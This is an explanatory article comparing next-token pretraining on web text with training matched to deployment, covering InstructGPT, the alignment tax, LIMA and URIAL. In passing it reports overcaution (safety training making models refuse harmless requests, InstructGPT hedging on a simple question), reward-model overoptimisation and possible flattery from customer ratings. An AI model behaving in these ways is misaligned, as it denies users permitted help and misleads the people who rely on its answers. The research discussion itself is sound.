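# Training language models on tasks like their deployed use, compared with next-token prediction on internet text

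## What next-token prediction rewards and what users want

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models, and so do the agents that now write software. The models get most of their knowledge from next-token prediction, in which developers run a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, through the network and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. People then use the finished model to answer questions and do work, which looks rather different from predicting the next token of existing text. Matched training is training whose data, loss or reward resembles that use, and it is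 reasonable to ask whether doing more of it, or starting it earlier, would make models more useful or cheaper to build.

Developers already train models in phases, and the later phases mostly resemble deployment. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a current example. The largest model was first pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes most of the computing and produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. Midtraining on about 1.9 trillion more tokens kept the next-token objective but shifted the data toward long documents, reasoning, code and records of agents at work. (Midtraining has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining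 and post-training that mixes specialised data with general text.) Post-training then changed the objective as well. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, the outcome is scored, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers trained five specialist copies with RL, merged them, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction again, but on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour.

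### Three objectives

The loss that pretraining minimises, in nearly the notation of Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, is

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training texts, $|D|$ is their number, $x$ is one text made up of tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The term $\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The logarithm turns each probability into a penalty, so a token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Chaudhari and colleagues derive this loss from the aim of bringing the model's distribution over texts as close as possible to the distribution that produced the training texts. A perfect model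 by this measure would produce each possible continuation of a page as often as the web would.

Supervised fine-tuning commonly uses a response-only loss. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) sets it beside the pretraining loss, and the only real change is a switch on each token:

$$L_{\text{resp}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{t+1}}\sum_t m_{t+1}\,\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\right]$$

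The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over training conversations. The switch $m_{t+1}$ is 1 when the token belongs to the assistant's reply and 0 when it belongs to the user, the system's instructions or the output of a tool. The fraction in front divides by the number of reply tokens. The model still reads the question, but training does not reward it for predicting the question's tokens.

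Reinforcement learning maximises something of another sort, an expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[R(c,o)\big]$$

A prompt $c$ comes from $\rho$, the distribution of prompts that users send. The model generates an output $o$, and $R(c,o)$ is the score of that output for that prompt. The formula contains no human-written answer, though in practice developers often keep a link to human-written answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted $\beta\log[\pi_\theta(o\mid c)/\pi_0(o\mid c)]$ from the score to keep the model from drifting far from where it began. Here $\pi_0$ is the model before RL and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

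Chaudhari and colleagues use the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between the training objective of capturing the statistics of language and the deployment objective of meeting a particular user's goals. They point out that for many requests, such as asking for a funny reply, nobody can write the user's goal down as a formula, which makes it hard to train on that goal directly.

### Four places where the gap opens

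Little web text is in formats meant to teach or answer questions, whereas most messages to ChatGPT ask for something. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a small classifier to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by format. Personal blogs made up 22.9 percent, product pages 11.5, news articles 9.0 and comment sections 8.3, while tutorials made up 3.6 percent, question-and-answer forums 0.8 and pages of frequently asked questions 0.4. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to label about 1.1 million conversations, and estimated that 49 percent of messages seek information or advice, 40 percent ask for some output or task, and 11 percent only express something. Practical guidance, information and writing covered nearly 80 percent of use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that these were still the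 three most common uses by August 2026, when more than a billion people used the product. Format is a crude measure of the difference between web text and what users want, since a personal blog may contain the exact advice somebody is looking for.

Even text made up entirely of questions and answers can leave a mismatch, because the plain next-token loss also counts the questions, which an assistant never has to write. The problem is more pressing for agents, whose records are full of file dumps and error logs returned by tools. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) warns that predicting this long, noisy material may take capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. But the same paper notes that other groups deliberately include tool responses in the loss so that the model learns how its environment reacts. A model may therefore benefit from learning to predict some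 tokens it will never write.

Next-token training also has the model continue only text written by other people. If it puts most of its probability on a wrong word at position 50, the training program still feeds it the right word at position 51, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish this procedure, known as teacher forcing, from generation, where the model must continue from its own output. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), a model that always gets the correct history in training never learns to recover from failure. Response-only training doesn't fix this, because it also uses teacher forcing. A popular but weaker objection is that errors pile up during generation. If the chance of error at each token is 0.01, the chance of at least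 one error in 200 tokens is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 0.866. Treating this as the chance of a bad answer assumes that one wrong token spoils the whole answer and that nothing later can repair it, which is too strong for most prose.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary pairing words with integers and asked them to keep a running sum as words came in, a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models also showed this effect. They hypothesize that next-token training causes it, because another mistake is the likely continuation of a run of mistakes. That may be right, but they varied the history and not the training, and the recent models they tested that reason before answering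 did not show the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that results differed between models. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on a problem hardly predicted accuracy on the same problem after two wrong answers in earlier assistant turns (a correlation of 0.13), but for Gemini 2.5 Pro it predicted it fairly well (0.73).

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that in some tasks teacher forcing keeps the model from learning the right procedure at all. They built graphs in which several paths run out from a start node, and trained models to write down the path that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because after it the model can follow a single edge onward from each node. In training, the model sees the correct first step when it predicts the second, so it can predict almost every token without learning to find the path that reaches the goal. Both architectures they tried failed on new graphs of the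 same kind. Training the model to predict several future tokens at once avoided the failure in some settings.

The last difference is between typical text and good text. Stiennon and colleagues observe that the likelihood of human writing does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing an unexpected synonym, and that a model trained on it has to give probability to bad examples as well as good ones. Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) make the same criticism in *EMO*. The loss raises the probability of the token that occurred and treats every other token as equally wrong, so it favours covering everything people write over avoiding poor text. Training can also favour frequent claims over true ones. *PretrainRL* (2026) names the uneven frequency of facts in the corpus as a primary source of hallucination, in which models confidently state falsehoods.

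Next-token prediction rewards something different from what users want even when the training texts match the deployed use exactly. Stiennon and colleagues trained baseline models on people's own summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on the same task. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further, using RL against a learned model of human preferences, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. People preferred the summaries from a baseline ten times its size 43 percent of the time. The researchers estimate that longer summaries explain about five points of the advantage. RL also adds a score for quality and trains the model on its own output, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

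### An invented forum

The numbers in this example are made up. Someone posts a question on a forum, and a perfect predictor, one with the lowest possible next-token loss, continues the page. The middle column shows how often each kind of post comes next over many such pages. Experts write one post in ten, and the right-hand column shows the same breakdown for their posts alone.

| Next post | Any author | Expert author |
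|---|---|---|
| Another question | 30% | 10% |
| Idle chat | 35% | 15% |
| Wrong answer | 15% | 5% |
| Right answer | 20% | 70% |

If only a right answer helps, the predictor's continuation helps the asker 20 times in 100. The predictor correctly reproduces the forum, where most posts are not helpful. A system that always produced the most likely kind of post would do even worse, because it would chat every time. If a line at the top of the reply says that an expert wrote it, the predictor helps 70 times in 100 without further training. Of every 100 posts, 10 come from experts and 7 are right answers from experts, so the probability of a right answer given an expert author is $0.07/0.10 = 0.70$.

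If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, those two figures are also the expected reward $J$. Training on that reward would raise $J$ above 0.70, at least on questions where the model sometimes gives the right answer and the scorer can recognise it. So part of the gap between prediction and use may come from which author the model continues as, and that part should take little effort to close. The rest is harder to close, because naming a better author doesn't help the asker when the expert is wrong too or when no one on the web ever worked out the answer.

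### What web text has going for it

Web text contains many questions and answers in absolute terms. *MFAQ* (2021) collected 155 million question-answer pairs from 24 million pages by searching for one markup tag. If question-and-answer forums made up 0.8 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the share reported by Wettig and colleagues, they would supply 120 billion tokens. Predicting such text well is also demanding, because being able to solve a problem helps a great deal in giving high probability to the last line of its worked solution. Chatterji and colleagues describe pretraining as teaching the model a compact representation of text, after which learning to respond well takes only a reasonable number of examples.

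Predicting one token at a time does not in itself rule out a good assistant. Bachmann and Nagarajan grant that, by the chain rule of probability, a product of next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over texts, including that of an ideal assistant's replies. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) cites evidence that models trained only to predict the next token still form internal representations of people and places that span many tokens.

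A result from Wettig and colleagues counts against the simplest argument for matching training data to a model's deployed use. They searched for the mix of web formats that would best prepare a model for MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. The search could multiply any format's share of the data by up to 6.5. It multiplied the share of question-and-answer forums by only 3, to 2.4 percent, and that of academic writing by 6.2, while personal blogs remained the largest share at 26.4 percent. The search relied on very small models, with 50 million parameters.

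Next-token prediction on web text needs nobody to write model answers or grade attempts, because the next token is already in the text. Matched training can also take much more computing than its final runs show. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing used to develop Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter base model took 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor). Post-training took another 7,128 for the version that follows instructions and 96,561 for the version that reasons at length, which is under 1 percent and about 9 percent of the base. But experiments and failed runs made up 82.2 percent of all the computing, and their share was larger in post-training (over 91 percent in every stage) than in pretraining (68.5 percent). Each hour of final post-training therefore required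 more than eleven hours of computing in total, compared with about three for each hour of final pretraining. Generating synthetic data took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different type of chip, which Morrison and colleagues list separately.

Any comparison between matched training and web-text prediction therefore has to test whether matched training makes the model more useful for what people do with it. It also has to test whether matched training achieves the same usefulness at a lower total cost, including the cost of making the data and running discarded experiments.

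## InstructGPT: training on customers' requests and human rankings

GPT-3, which OpenAI pretrained on web text in 2020, could do many tasks if a customer phrased the request as the start of a suitable document. In January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 with a family of models called InstructGPT as the default on its API, the service developers use to send text to the company's models. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explained the change. The new models had GPT-3's architecture and pretraining, plus further training on requests from customers. Comparing the two families therefore gives an idea of what a fairly small amount of training on tasks like a model's deployed use adds to pretraining on web text.

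### Two forerunners from 2020

Pierse and Lu (2020), in *Aligning the Pretraining and Finetuning Objectives of Language Models*, changed the pretraining. They worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing and needed small, fast models for two jobs: marking the names of things in a search query, and deciding whether a string of letters is a valid acronym for something named in a passage. Their models learned by filling in masked words rather than predicting the next one. During pretraining, they also trained the models on a practice version of each job, which needed no human labels. For the first job, the model predicted where Wikipedia's hyperlinks begin and end. For the second, it learned to recognise fake acronyms made from the initials of random runs of words.

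The practice task raised accuracy on acronyms from 63.9 to 73.8 percent, with the model's size and the number of pretraining examples held fixed and 200 labelled examples for fine-tuning. Without the practice task, the model needed 1,000 labelled examples to do as well as it did with the task and 150 examples. The gain on marking names was only 3.3 points. Pierse and Lu think this is because filling in masked words already teaches a model most of what it needs to spot a name, but little about spelling. If so, matched training helps most when ordinary pretraining teaches little of what a task requires. Their tasks were very narrow, though, and each needed its own specially designed practice task.

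The other forerunner was the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, in which RL against a learned model of human preferences beat supervised training of a much larger model. They also tested whether likelihood could stand in for human judgement. When people compared two summaries from the RL-trained model, the supervised model's probabilities predicted their choices no better than chance, while the learned reward model agreed with them 62 percent of the time. But when the researchers optimised too hard against an early version of the reward model, its scores became negatively correlated with what people preferred. RL on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling. The team lacked the resources to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the project doesn't show whether ranking summaries is a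 better use of labellers' time than writing them.

### Demonstrations, rankings, reinforcement

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to whatever customers asked for. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on a web page called the Playground. The labellers had to write the first prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. This kind of training is supposed to match how people use models, but that use depends partly on which models they already have.

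The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, using demonstrations written by labellers. They trained for 16 passes over this data. The models were overfitting after one pass, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes kept improving the ratings people gave them. So next-token loss was a poor guide to which version people would like, even when it was measured on text written specifically for training.

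For the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. The researchers then trained a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number $r$. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,o_w,\,o_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(c,o_w)-r(c,o_l)\big)\Big]$$

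Here $c$ is the prompt, $o_w$ is the output the labeller preferred and $o_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the labeller prefers $o_w$. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred output scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The penalty depends only on the difference in scores, so the researchers could choose the zero point, and they set it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

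The third step was RL with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. The model received one of about 31,000 customer prompts and wrote a reply, and the reward model scored it. In the notation used earlier, the full objective is

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\left[r(c,o)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid c)}{\pi_0(o\mid c)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

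The $\beta$ term penalises drift from the supervised model, as in the summarisation project. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a reply that is 100 times as likely as under $\pi_0$ loses about 0.09 points of reward. The reward model learned mostly from outputs of supervised models, and the penalty discourages replies unlike those outputs, for which the scores are unreliable. Human ratings were poor both with no penalty and with $\beta=2$, and best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, is ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers added it to repair some damage described below, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with it.

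### What the labellers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues show this result in a graph of how often each model beat a common baseline, but don't give a percentage. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3 percent of the time, and 71 ± 4 percent of the time when GPT-3 also received a prompt with examples to get it to follow instructions. Both ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

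That drop shows how much of the gap came from GPT-3 not using abilities it already had. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the baseline used the one that scored best with the reward model. On the log-odds scale that the ranking loss uses, InstructGPT's lead fell from 1.73 (85 percent) to 0.90 (71 percent), so a couple of hours of prompt-writing removed roughly half of its advantage. This part of the gap can be closed with little effort, as with naming an expert author in the invented forum.

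One of the paper's sample prompts gives a short program and asks what a list in it is for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. It could answer the question, and did in about half of repeated attempts. Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a random web page.

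InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 in accuracy as well as tone. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models added information that wasn't there 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3 models. Raters also preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which addresses the concern that the test prompts favoured the new models.

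Training the largest model took little compute compared with its pretraining. The table measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64\times10^{19}$ operations.

| Stage (175-billion-parameter model) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
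| RL with pretraining data mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' requests, investing in this kind of training was more cost-effective than training larger models. Anyone who can use the small model saves more than the table shows, because the computing needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. But the table leaves out the reward model, the experimental runs and the labellers' wages. The researchers say that all of this came to a fraction of the cost of GPT-3 but give no price. The small model also depended on a larger one, since its reward came from a network with 6 billion parameters. The low share in the table was about five times as high for a later model, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length.

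### Why instruction format was not enough

InstructGPT's training combined demonstrations, rankings and customers' prompts, so its lead over GPT-3 doesn't show which of them mattered. The same paper includes a more informative control, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic tasks that also pair instructions with answers.

FLAN came from Google. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, judging the sentiment of a review and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote ten instruction templates for each. Then they trained a 137-billion-parameter model on most types of task and tested it on a type they had left out. Given no examples, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. When they trained without the instructions, using only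 inputs and outputs, the model did much worse on new types of task, so the instructions were doing real work. T0, from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), followed a similar recipe and often outperformed models many times its size. Judged by benchmarks, both were clear successes. (FLAN has since found a second use as midtraining data.)

GPT-3 trained on either FLAN or T0 did badly on customers' requests. It was about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and worse than the supervised model from InstructGPT's first step. Labellers preferred the FLAN version to that supervised model 29.8 ± 2 percent of the time, the T0 version 26.8 ± 2 percent, and the full InstructGPT 73.4 ± 2 percent. The FLAN and T0 versions had each trained on 896,000 examples, the stopping point with the highest reward-model score, while the supervised model had trained on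 13,000 prompts. All three started from the same base model and used supervised training without RL, but they differed in which tasks they practised and who wrote the answers.

The labellers' sorting of customers' prompts goes a long way to explain the result.

| Type of request | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
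| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classifying | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Generating text and brainstorming make up about 57 percent of customers' requests, and classification and question answering only about 18 percent. Academic datasets are weighted heavily toward classification and question answering, because a program can score a label or a short answer much more easily than a story. For its classification tasks, FLAN appended a list of the permitted answers to the prompt. A model trained on this data learns to follow instructions, but many of those instructions are to choose from a short list. Ouyang and colleagues add that public datasets don't contain a very wide variety of the inputs that real users would send.

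Contractors from the same team wrote the demonstrations and judged the outputs, so part of the gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 may reflect their preference for a model that had learned their own idea of a good reply. This is probably not the main reason, because a separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But that group was hired and instructed in much the same way, which still gives an advantage to a model trained to please the original team.

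Wei and colleagues found that FLAN training improved on the base model in only three of seven tasks that mostly amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph. They conclude that instruction tuning is not useful where the task already has the form of the pretraining objective. Pierse and Lu had seen something similar with names in search queries. Instruction tuning also made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen types of task, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT shows no such harm on customers' prompts, but its test requests came from the same source as its training requests.

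### The alignment tax

Matching its training to customers' requests hurt InstructGPT's results on public benchmarks. In the table, every 175-billion-parameter model received a few worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and their F1 score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the best ending for a passage, and BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human one.

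| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | RL alone | RL with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

RL alone lowered GPT-3's scores by about 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model do what people want. They worry that a high tax would push developers towards models that are more capable but less aligned.

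The last term of the objective was their remedy. For every RL episode, the researchers drew eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data and added the next-token gradient to the RL gradient. This recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and most of it on DROP and translation, raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, and left labellers' preferences about the same. It also doubled the training time. They also tried the simpler approach of raising $\beta$ to keep the model closer to where it began. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, values up to 100 times the default didn't restore the benchmark scores, and the reward fell sharply. The scores probably didn't recover because the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, and a model can stay close to its old behaviour on those while changing a good deal on passages from a reading test.

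Part of the alignment tax may come from the style of InstructGPT's answers. On DROP without worked examples, InstructGPT scored 15.2 and GPT-3 scored 27.5. With examples, the gap shrank from about 12 points to about 2. A handful of examples would hardly have restored a lost ability to read the passages. More likely, InstructGPT often gave fuller answers than the scoring method favors, and the examples showed it what sort of answer to give. Style can't explain the whole drop in scores, because the steep losses from RL alone remain even with examples.

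Mixing in web text can also bring back behaviour that post-training was meant to remove. In human ratings on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3, but the smallest did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers warn that the pretraining data may make undesirable behaviour more likely and suggest filtering it.

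### What labellers' preferences leave out

Labellers' preferences are evidence of usefulness, but they don't measure what a model is able to do. OpenAI says in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2 percent of the computing and data of pretraining. The preferences also have quirks. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by telling labellers to reward modesty about uncertain claims, which the reward model then learned to score highly. Training also didn't quite match the final evaluation, because they told labellers to put helpfulness first when judging training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation.

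The labellers were not the users, so they had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone. They agreed with one another only 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time, and usually a single labeller made each comparison. Using customers' own ratings would avoid the guessing but might train the model to flatter them. The prompts came from people experimenting in the Playground, not from finished products, and more than 96 percent were in English. For most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist, and the first people on it were OpenAI employees. The results might well carry over to other users, but the experiment can't establish whether they do.

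The comparison also doesn't include a model given matched training instead of web text. Every InstructGPT model began as a pretrained GPT-3, and the best ones trained on pretraining data again during RL. The experiment is strong evidence for adding matched training to next-token prediction, but it doesn't show how much of the next-token prediction was necessary.

### What later developers kept

By 2026 much of the method was still in use. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on preference learning, describes RLHF, usually with PPO, as a cornerstone of alignment, but notes that it takes a lot of computing and is sensitive to the reward model. *AlignTune* (Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit built around the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF-style optimisation. Its reward layer accepts fixed rules as well as learned preference models.

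A common replacement is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It keeps the pairwise loss but replaces $r(c,o)$ with $\beta\log[\pi_\theta(o\mid c)/\pi_0(o\mid c)]$. Training then directly raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. No new replies are sampled during training, so DPO is simpler to run and takes less compute. However, the model learns from a fixed set of replies, which another model may have written, so it trains less on its own output than it would with RL.

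Developers have also replaced many of the human labellers with models. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) collected 31,398 prompts, had three open models answer them and used an existing reward model to choose the better and worse replies. The mix of prompts reflects the lesson of the FLAN control, with 17,946 from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and only 365 from FLAN. Reward models trained on human judgements are still limited by them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that disagreement among people limits how accurate such a model can be, and that too much safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

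Researchers are still working on the alignment tax, and the term now covers more than it did. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce forgetting by choosing which preference pairs to train on, whereas Ouyang and colleagues mixed web text back into the training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the term for a different problem, the tendency of aligned models to give much the same answer every time. Benchmarks with one right answer per question would hardly detect this.

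## How little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant

OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that holds generally, matched training is a cheap last step, and a developer who wants a more capable model should spend on pretraining. If matched training also adds ability, far more of it is worth doing. From 2023 on, several groups tested this by seeing how little a base model needs to behave like an assistant.

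### A thousand examples, or three

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, the post-training that makes it an assistant, only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without rankings or RL.

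Most of this matched data was web text. Zhou and colleagues selected 400 Stack Exchange answers, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit for their quality, and formatted each as a prompt and a response. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of academic tasks. In the example of the invented forum, they were teaching the model to always continue as the expert author.

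Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43 percent of prompts, and preferred GPT-4's on the other 57 percent. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, LIMA's answers were judged equal or better 65 percent of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. However, the team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts itself, and admits there was significant contact between the people who wrote test prompts and those who wrote training prompts.

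Two smaller experiments support the hypothesis more directly. In the first, training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the ratings that ChatGPT gave its answers, while filtering the examples for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. In the second, LIMA, fine-tuned without any conversations, gave excellent replies in 45.2 percent of conversation turns. Adding 30 example conversations to the fine-tuning data raised this to 76.1 percent. Thirty conversations are probably too few to teach a model to converse, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

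*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) got base models to answer like assistants without further training. Its method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request, which contain general instructions and three example exchanges in the style of a polite assistant. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its developer's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B scored 3.33 with a bare template, 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after RLHF. The weaker Llama-2-7B scored 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below its RLHF version at 4.47.

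Lin and colleagues also had an aligned model write an answer and checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the text before it. The aligned model's token was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The rest were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry". But this measure favours the base model, because it always continues from the aligned model's words, and continuing a good answer is much easier than starting one. A single token can also determine whether an answer is a refusal or whether a sum is correct, so the share of tokens that changed is a poor measure of how much ability changed.

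The URIAL prompt also works less well in longer conversations. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades the replies from 1 to 10. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the released GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Part of the drop came from the prompt's examples, which were all single exchanges. Two-turn examples raised the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to 6.44, but its fine-tuned version scored 7.73.

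Zhao and colleagues found that some of URIAL's success came from how Lin's group sampled tokens. Always taking the most probable token and penalising repetition gave the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 a score of 6.61 on first questions with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The fine-tuned version did about equally well under every sampling setting they tried. They also gave models the same examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. With good examples, the two methods did almost equally well on first questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. So a developer can get a decent first reply from a base model with very little work. Training mainly makes the good behaviour last through a conversation and hold across sampling settings.

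### Scores that keep rising

LIMA and URIAL were tested mostly on chat, where style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on tasks that a benchmark can mark right or wrong, including mathematics, coding and questions that require combining two facts. They used up to 10,000 examples. The score $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

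$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. The rule has to fail eventually, since accuracy can't pass 100 percent, but the scores did not level off after a hundred or a thousand examples as the hypothesis would suggest.

Their most useful comparison holds the number of examples fixed. They trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. On new GSM8K problems the LIMA version got 14.7 percent right and the mathematics version 46.5 percent. Yet when they gave both sets of answers to GPT-4o, with the judging instructions from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the other's 0.24 percent. That seriously weakens the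 evidence from LIMA's preference ratings, at least for tasks with right answers. (Models trained to copy a chatbot's answers can impress judges in the same way.)

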